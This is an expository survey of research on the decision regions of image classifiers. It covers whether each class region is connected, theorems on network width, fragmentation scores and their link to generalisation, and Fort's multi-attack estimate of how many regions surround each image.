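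The search algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues first samples the labels along the straight line between the two inputs, where each point is a weighted average of them. If the label changes, the algorithm takes the midpoint of the line. If the midpoint has the wrong label, the algorithm moves it by the smallest change that restores the right one. It then repeats the procedure on each half of the path, adding corners as needed, so the final path is a chain of straight segments.

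Fawzi and colleagues ran the search on CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used three kinds of endpoints, with 1,000 pairs of each:

- two photographs with the same predicted label
- a photograph and an adversarial example, made by slightly changing a photograph with a different label until the network gave it the first photograph's label
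- a photograph and an image of random noise, changed in the same way

The algorithm found a path for every pair. The conference version of the work, *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), also concludes that deep networks learn connected class sets.

The experiment also included adversarial examples, such as photographs of other things that were changed slightly so that the classifier labels them "puma". The paths suggest that these images lie in the same region as the real pumas, rather than in tiny separate pockets. If so, that region extends to inputs that look nothing like a puma and are close to photographs with other labels.

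Most of the paths were nearly straight. On networks trained on ImageNet, a random mixture of two photographs with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time. At most about 80% of the straight lines between such pairs can therefore lie entirely inside the class set, since every mixture on such a line keeps the label. Mixtures of five or more photographs usually lost the label. The class sets are therefore not convex, even if they are connected.

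Fawzi and colleagues also show a case where the straight line between two photographs crosses four other regions and the label changes at least five times. The algorithm still found a bent path between the photographs that keeps the same label throughout.

### One region that looks like two

A cat region in three-dimensional space could be shaped like a horseshoe standing on its two ends, with dog everywhere else. The horseshoe's centre line is the upper half of a circle of radius 1, and the cat region contains every point within 0.2 of that line. A horizontal plane at height 0.5 cuts through both arms and shows two cat patches, about 0.87 to either side of the middle, with dog between them. From this slice, we would count two cat regions. A vertical plane through the whole horseshoe shows one cat region, and a horizontal plane at height 2 shows none.

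The path-finding algorithm can show that the two patches are connected. The midpoint between them is dog, and the nearest cat point is 0.3 above it, on the underside of the arch. If the algorithm moves the midpoint slightly into the arch and repeats the procedure on both halves, it eventually builds a path along the arch.

Extra dimensions also make it easier for several classes to be connected at once. The square in the grid example has corners labelled A B in the top row and B A in the bottom row. Paths that stay inside the square can join the two A corners or the two B corners, but not both. With a third dimension, the A corners can be joined above the square and the B corners below it. The same can happen with any number of patches, so a slice can be full of small patches even if each class has a single connected decision region.

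### Filling a loop

Suppose the cat region is a triangular frame with a photograph at each corner. Any mixture of two photographs lies on the frame and is classified as cat, but an equal mixture of all three falls in the opening and is not. This could be one reason mixtures of several photographs lose their label. In a plane, the opening is a hole in the cat region. In a higher-dimensional space, the region might also include a surface that bulges over the opening like a tent. The loop around the frame would then have a filling, which is a surface inside the region with the loop as its edge. A connected set in which every loop has a filling is called simply connected.

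Swaminathan and Akgün looked for such fillings in trained networks. They built each loop by joining four images with the same predicted label, using the path-finding algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues. They made a four-sided patch from mixtures of the four images and checked the labels on a grid of points. If any point had the wrong label, they split the patch into four smaller ones and moved any new interior corner with the wrong label back into the class, keeping the loop fixed.

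A patch passed if every grid point had the right label. It also passed, without a grid check, if its four corners had the right label and were close enough together. The threshold was half a grey level on the 0-to-255 scale, measured as the root-mean-square difference over all pixel values. A loop counted as filled only if every patch passed within 14 rounds of splitting.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels on six networks, two of them vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). All 6,000 loops passed, and none needed more than 10 rounds. The effort varied widely:

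| Network | Loops filled without splitting | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| Swin-T | 41.5% | 4,462 |

Each loop contains four paths, so the experiment adds 24,000 paths on newer networks to the 3,000 from CaffeNet. The 24,000 include the paths from 61 loops that Swaminathan and Akgün completed after the first run by replacing an unsuitable image or repeating a run with missing output.

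The number of patches is a poor measure of a region's complexity, because it also depends on which images form the loop and in what order. Swaminathan and Akgün connected the same four images in other orders on ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-T. In about one class in five, changing the order changed whether the loop needed any splitting. All 800 of these extra loops also passed.

### A test with a known hole

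Filling every loop would not be evidence against holes if the method also filled loops around real ones. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore built an artificial class set with a hole in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The set is a flat ring in two of the coordinates, and the other 3,070 can take any value. With only one extra coordinate, the set would be the wall of an endless pipe. A loop running around the pipe inside its wall cannot be filled without leaving the wall, because any surface bounded by the loop must cross the hollow centre.

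The method correctly failed to fill this loop when the hole's radius was 0.5, 1, 4 or 12 grey levels, on the same root-mean-square scale as the threshold. When the radius was 0.25 or less, it missed the hole and reported a filling. A second loop, which did not go around the hole, passed without any splitting at every radius. Swaminathan and Akgün caution that the smallest detectable hole may differ for other shapes.

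Filling loops does not rule out every kind of hole. If a cat region in three or more dimensions contains a ball-shaped pocket classified as dog, a surface can pass around the pocket, so every loop can still be filled. The 6,000 filled loops are therefore compatible with any number of closed pockets of other classes, each of which would be an extra decision region.

### Trained and untrained networks

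Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. All 2,000 loops in two trained networks passed, compared with 877 of 1,520 in two untrained ones. The other 643 still had unfinished patches after 14 rounds, but this does not prove that they have no filling.

This looks like evidence that training simplifies the class sets, but Swaminathan and Akgün had to alter the untrained networks before they could test them. One untrained network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so they subtracted from each class score its average over the test images.

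For example, suppose an untrained network's cat score is always between 4.99 and 5.01 and its dog score between 2.99 and 3.01, so it labels every image cat. After we subtract the averages of 5 and 3, both scores lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and these small fluctuations decide the label. Subtracting the averages moves the decision boundary into the middle of the images, where the original network had none.

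The failures therefore occurred in a classifier that the adjustment helped to create. Without the adjustment, loops in the untrained network would probably have been the easiest to fill, since it gives every test image the same label. The selection of classes also differs, because all 100 classes had enough suitable images in the trained networks, but only 77 and 75 did in the adjusted ones.

In one network, loops became easier to fill early in training and then harder again. The median number of patches needed fell from about 25,900 after one pass through the training data to 6,500 after three passes, then rose to 16,000 after thirty.

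### Networks that can have only one region per class

For some network designs, one can prove that every class set is connected, however the network was trained. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, give three conditions that together guarantee this:

- No hidden layer has more units than the layer before it, and the first has no more units than the network has inputs.
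- Each hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, which here means that no unit's weights are a weighted sum of the other units' weights.
- The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, is continuous, always increases and can produce every real number.

Leaky ReLU meets the third condition because it multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number, whereas ordinary ReLU does not because it sets them all to zero.

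The proof works backwards from the class scores. The scores are affine functions of the last hidden layer's outputs, so each class occupies a single convex region in the space of those outputs. Reversing the activation function stretches or squeezes this region along each axis but leaves it connected. Reversing the weighted sums also leaves it connected if the layer has no more units than inputs and its weights have full rank, because each combination of weighted sums then comes from either one input or a flat set of inputs, and these sets are all parallel. Repeating both steps for each layer shows that the class's region in input space is connected too.

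If a layer has more units than inputs, its outputs occupy only a thin sheet within a larger space. That sheet can meet a connected region of the space in two separate pieces, just as a plane can cut across both arms of a horseshoe. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with one input and two units, whose outputs form a line in a plane.

A hidden layer with one more unit than the number of inputs can be enough for a network to learn disconnected decision regions. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and one hidden layer on data in which one class formed several separate clusters. With two hidden units, the decision region of each class was connected, and the network misclassified 122 training points. With three units, the network learned disconnected regions and misclassified 72 points. With 50 units, it classified every training point correctly.

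It also matters that the layers never widen again. In another of their examples, a network with inputs *x* and *y* has one unit in its first layer and two in its second. No layer has more units than there are inputs, but the second is wider than the first. The network predicts one class wherever *x* + *y* is above 2 or below −4, so a strip of the other class separates the first class's two regions.

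For networks with a single hidden layer, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the theorem holds even if the activation function does not produce every real number, so it also covers functions such as the sigmoid, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. *Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020) gives another proof of the theorem for deeper networks.

### ReLU and the range of valid pixels

The theorem for deeper networks fails for ordinary ReLU. Nguyen and colleagues give a counterexample with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. Along the vertical axis, points below 1 belong to the first class, points between 1 and 4 to the second, and points above 4 to the first again. No path in the plane joins the two regions of the first class without leaving that class.

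Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, give a similar counterexample and prove a weaker result that does include ReLU. If no hidden layer has more units than there are inputs, every decision region is unbounded, so none can be a closed pocket, though a class may still have several regions.

However, Beise and colleagues show that class sets can be disconnected within a bounded range even in these narrow networks, and that the same construction works with leaky ReLU. A class set that is connected in the whole input space may therefore be connected only through points outside the valid pixel range, which are not images.

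*When Can Neural Networks Learn Connected Decision Regions?* (Le and Phung, 2019) claims to extend the theory to ReLU, the sigmoid and other common functions, but its central theorem is false as stated. According to the theorem, in networks with activation functions such as leaky ReLU, a class set is connected exactly when the score combinations in which that class scores highest form a connected set. But a network with four leaky ReLU units can give cat the score |*x*| − 1 + *y* and dog the score *y*. Cat then scores higher where *x* is below −1 or above 1, so it has two separate regions. The points (*x*, *y*) and (−*x*, *y*) have identical scores, so both regions produce the same score combinations, which form one connected set.

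### Whether image networks meet the conditions

Typical image networks do not meet the conditions of these theorems. The network that Swaminathan and Akgün trained on CIFAR-100 has 3,072 inputs, and its first layer has 65,536 units, 64 for each of the 32 × 32 pixel positions. It also uses ordinary ReLU. This design allows several regions per class and closed pockets, so the theorems cannot explain why all the network's loops had fillings.

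Nguyen and colleagues recommend a layer wider than the input, because the correct set of images for each class is unlikely to be connected. To show what can go wrong without one, they rotated a handwritten 1 to create two classes, one tilted by at most 5 degrees and the other by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. They trained a leaky ReLU network with 784 inputs and 784 hidden units, which by their theorem has to connect the left-tilted and right-tilted digits.

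One path between two images of the tilted class passed through an adversarial example for the upright class. The network's confidence in the "tilted" label was 0.99 at every step shown.

On the MNIST digits, Beise and colleagues found no special improvement in accuracy when the width of ReLU networks exceeded the number of inputs, 784. The theoretical limit may matter little for a task that a narrower network can learn well.

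### What the path and loop tests could miss

Both experiments check labels only at sampled points, so they could miss a thin strip of another class. Swaminathan and Akgün examined two filled Swin-T loops more closely and found the wrong label at six of 8,450 points. All six were inside patches that had passed because their corners were close together.

"Close together" is also less strict than it sounds. Changing each of the 150,528 pixel values in an ImageNet input by half a grey level moves the image a straight-line distance of about 194 grey levels, as far as changing a single pixel value by 194. When Swaminathan and Akgün used other thresholds, 13 of 588 attempts failed because the program could not move a corner back into the class.

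Isolated pockets are easy to miss if few photographs lie in them. If one photograph in 100 were in a pocket of its own, about 20 of the 1,000 photograph pairs tested on CaffeNet would have had no connecting path. If the figure were one in 10,000, we would expect only 0.2 such pairs, and the test would probably have found none. The test also averaged only about one pair for each of the 1,000 classes. Swaminathan and Akgün tested every class, but they used the first four suitable images for each label instead of a random selection.

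The adversarial and noise endpoints lie further from ordinary photographs, but only in places that the method for changing labels reaches. Neither experiment would detect a pocket that contains no photographs and that this method never reaches.

Some of the paths may also pass through inputs that are not valid images. The pixel values of a mixture of two valid images always stay between 0 and 255, but when the algorithm moves a point to restore its label, the new point can fall outside that range. If the valid range in the horseshoe example ended at height 0.5, the arch would lie outside it, and the two arms would be separate cat regions among the valid inputs.

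## Counting decision regions on slices through training images

Researchers count the decision regions on a line or plane through a few real images to see how often a network's label changes between them. Two regions that are separate on this slice may join outside it, so the count is not the number of regions in the full input space. Counts still differ widely between networks, and networks with higher counts usually make more errors on new images.

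### How the count works

The procedure for one network has five steps:

1. Pick two or three training images at random.
2. Take the line segment between the two images, or the plane through the three.
3. Choose evenly spaced points on this slice. Each point is a weighted mixture of the chosen images.
4. Run the network on every point and record the label.
5. Join neighbouring points that have the same label, and count the resulting groups.

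Averaging over many slices gives the network's region count. Somepalli and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022 and called it the fragmentation score. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues adopted it two years later in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*

The main experiments choose their slices differently:

| Work | Images in each slice | Slice | Slices per network | Lowest possible average |
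|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues | three, from any classes | plane | 1,000 | 2.71 |
| Mouton and colleagues | three with the same label | plane | 500 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | two, from any classes | segment | 100 | 1.9 |

The last column assumes that the network gives every chosen image its training label and that the data set has ten equally common classes, as CIFAR-10 does. Two random images then have different labels 90% of the time, so the average count is at least 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. Three random images have 2.71 different labels on average. An average count of 3 is close to this minimum, but it is three times the minimum of 1 for images of one class. Somepalli and colleagues also ran their count on images of one class.

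On a plane through three images, Somepalli et al. and Mouton et al. sample a rectangle around the triangle the images form. At least half of this rectangle lies outside the triangle. Each point there is a weighted sum of the images with at least one negative weight, so its pixel values can fall outside the valid range. Li et al. define their count only on the triangle.

Slices through real images contain far more decision regions than slices through images of random pixels. When Somepalli and colleagues drew planes through random-pixel images, each network assigned only one label or a few to almost the whole plane. DenseNet, for example, labelled all of them "bird". They also prove that a network whose output changes slowly enough with its input has nearly the same output for most random-pixel images. This is because the effects of thousands of independent pixels largely cancel, just as the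 average of thousands of dice rolls is almost always close to 3.5.

Li and colleagues' measurements on longer segments fit this pattern. Segments between two training images crossed 3.56 regions on average, and extending each segment to seven times its length raised the average to 6.39. The original segments therefore crossed about 2.56 borders on average, and the six added lengths together crossed only about 2.83. Borders were more than five times as dense between the images as beyond them, although coarser sampling of the longer segments could explain part of the difference.

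### Double descent

A very small network cannot fit its training images. As many neural networks grow, their error on test images follows a pattern called double descent. The error falls at first, then rises as the network starts to fit accidental features of the training set. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit its training set, and then falls again. Classical statistics suggests that it would keep rising.

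*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) credits the discovery to Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, and cites a later finding by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues that the peak grows when more training labels are wrong. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) shows this on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels on 0%, 10% and 20% of the training images. The peak appeared in all three cases, but wrong labels made it higher and moved it towards larger networks, because mislabelled images make the training set harder to fit.

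Somepalli and colleagues used double descent to test whether region counts follow test error. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. They varied the width parameter *k*, which sets the number of filters in each layer, from 1 to 64, the standard width. They trained one series of networks on clean labels and another with random wrong labels on 20% of the training images. These wrong labels stayed the same in every run. All test labels were correct.

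With the noisy labels, test error reached a first low at *k* = 4, peaked at *k* = 10 and then fell steadily. The fragmentation score also peaked sharply as the networks crossed the threshold. In one plotted plane, the network with *k* = 4 gave only one of the three training images its correct label. At *k* = 10 all three were correct, but small regions of other classes broke up the plane, and most of these regions were gone by *k* = 20.

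With clean labels, the fragmentation score had a smaller peak near *k* = 7, but the test error had no clear peak, so fragmentation can increase somewhat without a visible rise in error.

At *k* = 10, the networks trained on noisy labels had fitted most of the correctly labelled images but not all of the mislabelled ones. Their training error reached zero only at much larger widths. In simple linear models, test error peaks exactly where training error reaches zero, so the two kinds of model match only approximately.

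Mouton and colleagues reproduced the result with a different network, which had four convolutional layers and was trained with wrong labels on 10% of the images. They trained three copies at each width and sampled 2,500 points on each of 500 planes, using the same planes for every network. The average number of regions again rose and fell with test error, and was higher with noisy labels than with clean ones.

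### Why barely fitted labels could produce extra regions

A single wrong label can create regions far from the mislabelled point. Suppose, for example, that seven training points lie on a line at −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. All are cats, but the one at 0 is mislabelled as a dog. The classifier fits a curve to the values 1 for cat and −1 for dog, and labels a point "cat" wherever the curve is positive.

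A quadratic has only three coefficients, too few to fit all seven points. Its best fit in the least-squares sense is 1/3 + 0.095*x*², which is positive everywhere. A sixth-degree polynomial has seven coefficients, and exactly one such polynomial fits every point:

1 − 2(1 − *x*²)(1 − *x*²/4)(1 − *x*²/9)

This curve is negative around the mislabelled point, between −0.64 and 0.64. It is also negative between −2.91 and −2.26 and between 2.26 and 2.91, where no training point is a dog. A more flexible model can fit the points with many different curves, including the one that joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

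| Curve | Regions between −3 and 3 | Share of the line wrongly labelled dog |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 0% |
| Sixth-degree polynomial | 7 | 43% |
| Straight lines between neighbours | 3 | 17% |

Any curve that fits the wrong label produces at least three regions. The other four come from the swings of a curve just flexible enough to pass through every point.

Somepalli and colleagues consider the same two sources of extra regions in neural networks: necessary regions around mislabelled images, and unnecessary oscillations. They conclude that the oscillations mainly cause the peak in test error. Wide networks also fit almost all the mislabelled images, yet they have fewer regions.

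In the plots for *k* = 10, the network gave the mislabelled images their wrong training labels, but these images lay very close to a border. At *k* = 64 they were in the middle of their regions. Somepalli and colleagues also found that the average distance to the border in random directions grew with width from *k* = 10 upwards, even for the mislabelled images alone. The regions around wrong labels therefore grew while test error fell, which is hard to explain if those regions caused most of the errors.

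They also trained networks of each width several times and compared the labels at the same points of a plane. Narrow and wide networks mostly agreed with their own reruns, but networks with widths near the threshold did not. The wrong labels were the same in every run, so any region needed to fit them should have reappeared each time. The result was the same whether they changed the random starting weights or the sampling of the training data.

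*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) also reports that test error was higher when decision boundaries varied more between training runs. The experiment used 100 ResNet-18 networks trained on sets of five sizes, and the boundaries varied less when the training set was larger. In a separate experiment with 20% of the labels wrong, the variation increased as the networks fitted the mislabelled examples.

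These results support the view that most of the extra regions are unnecessary, but they do not explain how training produces them. In the polynomial example, the curve oscillates because it is the only one that fits the data. A network near its threshold may similarly have few ways to fit its data, but nobody has shown that this forces its class scores to oscillate.

### Where in the network the fragments arise

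To look for the cause, Mouton and colleagues first tracked the count during training at *k* = 4, 10 and 64. The count was very low before training. After the first pass through the data, it rose and fell with the error on held-out images.

A low region count before training is weak evidence that a network is smooth, because a network that gives almost every image the same label has a single region on nearly every slice. Li and colleagues found an average of 1.13 regions before training, below the 1.9 needed to label random pairs of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Some of the increase during training therefore comes from the network learning to tell the classes apart.

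Mouton and colleagues then counted regions inside the network. They recorded the outputs of a hidden layer for three images, drew a plane through those three points, and passed every point on the plane through the remaining layers. The counts again peaked near the interpolation threshold, but they fell from each layer to the next and were lowest at the last convolutional layer.

Some of this fall is expected, because fewer layers remain to bend the boundaries. After the final hidden layer the class scores are affine, so each class can have only one region on a plane, and a ten-class network can have at most ten regions. The last layer that Mouton and colleagues measured had only one hidden layer after it. The trend alone therefore can't show that the early layers cause the fragmentation.

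Mouton and colleagues also checked the size of the weights, because large weights often go with poor generalisation and could make the scores change quickly. The overall size of each layer's weights changed smoothly with width, with nothing unusual at the peak. The average absolute weight did increase there in the first two convolutional layers, but it did so with both clean and noisy labels, even though the clean networks were less fragmented. The distance the weights moved during training gave almost the same information as their size. The researchers conclude that the mechanism remains unknown.

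### Predicting which networks generalise

Double descent experiments compare networks of one design that differ only in width. To test region counts on more varied networks, Mouton and colleagues used the PGDL benchmark (Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning). It contains eight groups of trained convolutional networks, and the networks in each group share an architecture type and a data set. A measure has to rank the networks in each group by generalisation gap, using only the networks and their training data.

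The benchmark's score reflects how much a measure reveals about the gap beyond what the training settings, such as depth or learning rate, already reveal. A measure that merely tracks one of these settings therefore scores poorly. On the four groups reserved for final testing, the average scores were:

| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Region count | 17.01 |
| Foreign-region coverage | 25.90 |
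| Foreign-class coverage | 25.94 |
| Constrained margin | 27.26 |

Foreign-class coverage is the share of the plane that has a different label from all three images. Foreign-region coverage also includes regions that share a label with any of the images but contain none of them. Constrained margin, an earlier measure also by Mouton and colleagues, is based on distance to the decision boundary. It had the best average of all the measures they compared.

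Counting regions doesn't measure how much of the plane each class covers. If a plane through three cat images has one dog region, the count is the same whether that region fills 1% of the plane or 40%. A network with 20 tiny dog regions has a higher count than one with a single large dog region, but it may give fewer points the wrong label.

The region count's score ranged from 2.53 to 37.14 across the four test groups. Mouton and colleagues also computed a rank correlation, which is 1 when the measure puts the networks in the right order and −1 when it reverses them. The correlation was 0.83 in the best group and −0.23 in the worst, where networks with more regions tended to have slightly smaller generalisation gaps. Counts in the last hidden layer had a correlation of 0.68 in that worst group, but they did worse than input-space counts in most other groups.

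### Learning rate, batch size and weight decay

Li and colleagues found much stronger correlations in 2025. They wanted a measure of complexity that depends only on what a network computes. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the size of the weights but leaves every class score, and therefore the region count, unchanged.

They trained three convolutional networks, ResNet18, EfficientNetB0 and SENet18, on CIFAR-10. For each they tried three values of three settings:

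- the learning rate (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001)
- the batch size, which is the number of images behind each update of the weights (256, 512 and 1,024)
- the weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each update (10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷)

This gives 27 combinations, each averaged over three runs. The correlation between region count and generalisation gap was 0.98 for each of the three architectures and 0.93 across all three together. Networks trained with larger learning rates or smaller batches had fewer regions and smaller gaps.

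Li and colleagues then varied the experiment in several ways:

| What they changed | Range of correlations |
|---|---|
| Nine architectures on CIFAR-10 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| The same nine on CIFAR-100 | 0.84 to 0.98 |
| The same nine on ImageNet | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| Slices of two to five dimensions | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| The optimisers Adam and Adagrad instead of plain stochastic gradient descent | 0.78 to 0.99 |
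| Segments from a training image in a random direction | 0.78 to 0.99 |

The correlation therefore holds for more than one data set and more than one kind of slice. But almost all of these tests use the same 27 combinations of settings, so they do not show whether it would hold for networks that differ in other ways. The PGDL groups are more varied, and the correlation is weaker in them and reverses once.

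### A theorem about learning rate

Li and colleagues also prove that, for a much simpler network, a larger learning rate lowers an upper bound on the region count. This network has one hidden layer of ReLU units without bias terms. Each unit's output has a fixed weight of 1 or −1 in the single class score, and the sign of the score decides between two classes. Gradient descent trains the first layer's weights on the squared error over all *N* training points at every step.

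The theorem assumes that every training input is at least a distance *r* from the origin, and that no unit's input is ever exactly zero at a training point. It also assumes that after some number of steps, the sharpness of the training loss (its curvature in the direction where it curves most) is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate.

The second assumption comes from experiments in which sharpness settles around 2/η, a pattern known as the edge of stability. For a loss of ½*cw*², with curvature *c*, each gradient descent step multiplies *w* by 1 − η*c*. If *c* exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so *w* changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. Gradient descent therefore can't settle where the loss is much sharper than 2/η.

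The proof connects sharpness to the number of regions through the units that switch on or off along a segment between two training points. Each unit switches at most once, and only if it is on at one end and off at the other. If *M* units switch, the score has at most *M* + 1 straight pieces. Each piece crosses zero at most once, so the segment passes through at most *M* + 2 regions. *M* is no larger than the number of units on at one end plus the number on at the other.

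The second step is to show that a network with many active units has a sharp loss. For a single training point *x*, the curvature equals the number of active units times the squared length of *x*. Over all the training points, the sharpness is at least *r*²/*N* times the average number of active units. A large learning rate η limits the sharpness, which limits the number of active units and therefore the number of regions. The average number of regions between two random training points is then at most of order *N*/(*r*²η).

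In practice the bound is very loose. The last line of the proof limits the average number of regions to 2*N*/*r*² times the sharpness, plus 2. With 50,000 training images, *r*² = 1,000, a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 2/0.1 = 20, the limit is 2,002. The averages Li and colleagues measured in their nine architectures ranged from about 2 to 20. The factor *N* is unavoidable in the worst case, such as points along a line with alternating labels, but Li and colleagues expect that a bound for realistic data could be tighter.

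Their experiments also used deep convolutional networks and small batches, while the theorem covers one hidden layer and full batches, so the theorem can't explain the effect of batch size. Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate on a cosine schedule, which typically ends close to zero. The bound grows without limit as η approaches zero, so it gives little information about such a network at the end of training, when they count its regions.

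### Whether more regions cause more errors

A correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that extra regions make a network generalise worse. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) describes how learning rate and batch size together affect the noise in each update, the stability of training and the speed of convergence. Any of these could change the region count and the generalisation gap separately. If the learning rate alone had a strong effect on both, the 27 networks would form three clusters along a line, and the correlation would be high even if regions had no effect on errors.

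The PGDL scores take the training settings into account, and region counts still carried some information, so the counts probably reflect more than the learning rate. But a third property of the network, such as how smooth its output scores are, could affect both the count and the errors.

Li and colleagues' measurements during training show that the count cannot determine the gap by itself. These are averages over the 27 settings for ResNet18:

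| Passes through the training data | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap (percentage points) | 11.2 | 7.3 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 30.4 | 31.6 |
| Region count | 3.14 | 3.02 | 3.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Correlation between the two | −0.53 | −0.29 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Between 20 and 200 passes, the average gap almost tripled, while the average count rose by only 4%. After 20 passes, networks with more regions tended to have smaller gaps. However, a small gap can also mean that a network has not yet learned much. For example, a network that mislabels 90% of both the training and the test images has a gap of zero. The gap is a better guide to generalisation late in training, when most of the networks fit their training data well.

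The number of regions can also vary independently of the number of errors. If the correct border between cat and dog on a line is at 0.5 and a network puts it at 0.8, the network mislabels everything in between but still has only two regions. A small extra region that contains no realistic images adds one to the count without adding any errors.

A direct test of whether having fewer regions improves generalisation would change only the number of regions. The closest available experiment uses mixup, a training method that adds mixtures of two images with correspondingly mixed labels. Each mixture lies on the line segment between its two images, and Li and colleagues count regions along the same kind of segment. In their ResNet18 networks, mixup reduced the region count and improved generalisation. This fits a causal explanation, but mixup also changes the training data and labels, so it may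 improve generalisation in some other way.

Randomly cropping and flipping the training images also lowered the region count, but the gain in test accuracy was larger and shifted the whole curve relating count to accuracy. Li and colleagues' networks could therefore have the same region count but different accuracies, depending on their training.

### Later evidence and other architectures

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, tested a related idea by estimating how much decision boundary a network has, rather than counting regions. They picked random points and used a quick adversarial attack to check whether a boundary lay within a very small distance of each one. The more boundary there is, the more points pass this check.

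They measured the boundary around training images and around points where the line segment between two images of different classes crosses the boundary. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each dataset, they varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each rate.

In convolutional networks, the amount of boundary around the training images was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. This agrees with the idea that simpler boundaries go with better generalisation. Around the crossing points, however, the amount of boundary generally increased with dropout, even over the range where accuracy was improving.

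This doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, since a single wavy border can have a large area without adding any regions. But whether a boundary counts as simpler depends on where and how researchers measure it. The pattern was also less stable in fully connected networks. On MNIST, raising the dropout rate reduced the boundary around the crossing points with one optimiser and increased it with another.

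Counts of linear regions and decision regions can move in opposite directions. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) lists every linear region of small two-input networks within a square. The number of linear regions tended to grow during training with 200 or 500 points. With 10,000 randomly labelled points it fell, and the network failed to form a useful decision boundary. In experiments by Somepalli and colleagues, wrong labels raised the fragmentation score, but mainly in networks just large enough to fit them. Their narrowest networks, which also could not fit the wrong labels, had few decision regions.

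There is much less evidence for transformers. Somepalli and colleagues plotted the decision regions of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and compared repeated training runs. With stochastic gradient descent, two runs of the transformer gave the same label at 75.13% of the sampled points, compared with 83.74% for ResNet-18. In one plane, the transformer also had a region labelled "automobile" where the convolutional networks had none.

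However, they reported fragmentation scores only for ResNet-18. Mouton and colleagues used only convolutional networks, as did Li and colleagues across nine architectures. No published work up to 2026 appears to have counted decision regions on slices for transformers or independently repeated Li and colleagues' correlations. Results for convolutional networks may not apply to other architectures, since fully connected networks had much more fragmented regions than the other designs in Somepalli and colleagues' plots.

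## One perturbation that gives many images different labels

Networks average between about 2 and 20 decision regions on a line segment between two training images. For the full input space, *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) estimates a far larger number of regions around each image, one with a hundred or more digits. The estimate comes from an attack that adds the same change to many images and moves each one to its own chosen class. The attack works, but it can do so with far fewer regions than the paper estimates.

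### The experiment

An ordinary adversarial attack looks for a change to one image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single change that alters the labels of most images, but the attacker doesn't choose the new labels. According to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), such changes generally push most images towards one common label.

Fort instead gave each image its own target label. The same perturbation might have to make the classifier label a cat "tree", a tortoise "plane" and a house "dinosaur". It moves every image the same distance in the same direction in input space, and each image has to land in a region with its target label.

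To find such a change, Fort added a trial version to every image and adjusted it to lower the average of the standard training loss, which measures how far an output is from its target. The network was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. The images were CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224×224 pixels, with targets drawn at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In batches of about 160 images or fewer, every image reached its target within 200 adjustments. In larger batches, more images in total reached their targets but some missed them, probably because the procedure favoured the easiest ones. Images of random noise worked about as well as photographs.

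Fort also varied the resolution of the images and the perturbation, rescaling the result to 224×224 for the network. Out of 1,024 images, the number classified as their target labels grew roughly with the logarithm of the resolution, a trend Fort judged by eye. Each doubling of the width therefore added about the same number of images.

The largest change to any single pixel value was smaller at higher resolutions, but Fort still describes it as "pretty large" compared with the standard limit of 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale. The paper's summary, however, calls the changes small.

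Two more comparisons used 128 CIFAR-10 images at 32×32 pixels. In the first, Fort averaged the class scores of up to ten small convolutional networks, and fewer images reached their targets as the number of networks grew. In the second, more images reached their targets on a ResNet-50 trained on randomly shuffled labels than on one trained on the real labels.

### From targets to a number of regions

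Fort derives the number of regions from a toy model. Each image has *N* cells around it, and in each cell the network is highly confident of one class. The cells' labels are random and independent, so with *C* classes a given perturbation gives any one image its target label with probability 1/*C*, and all *n* images their target labels with probability 1/*C*^*n*. With *N* cells to try, we expect *N*/*C*^*n* successes, so *N* has to be about *C*^*n* for us to expect one.

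For 100 images and 1,000 classes, this gives 1,000^100 = 10^300 cells around each image. For 100 images and ten classes, it gives 10^100.

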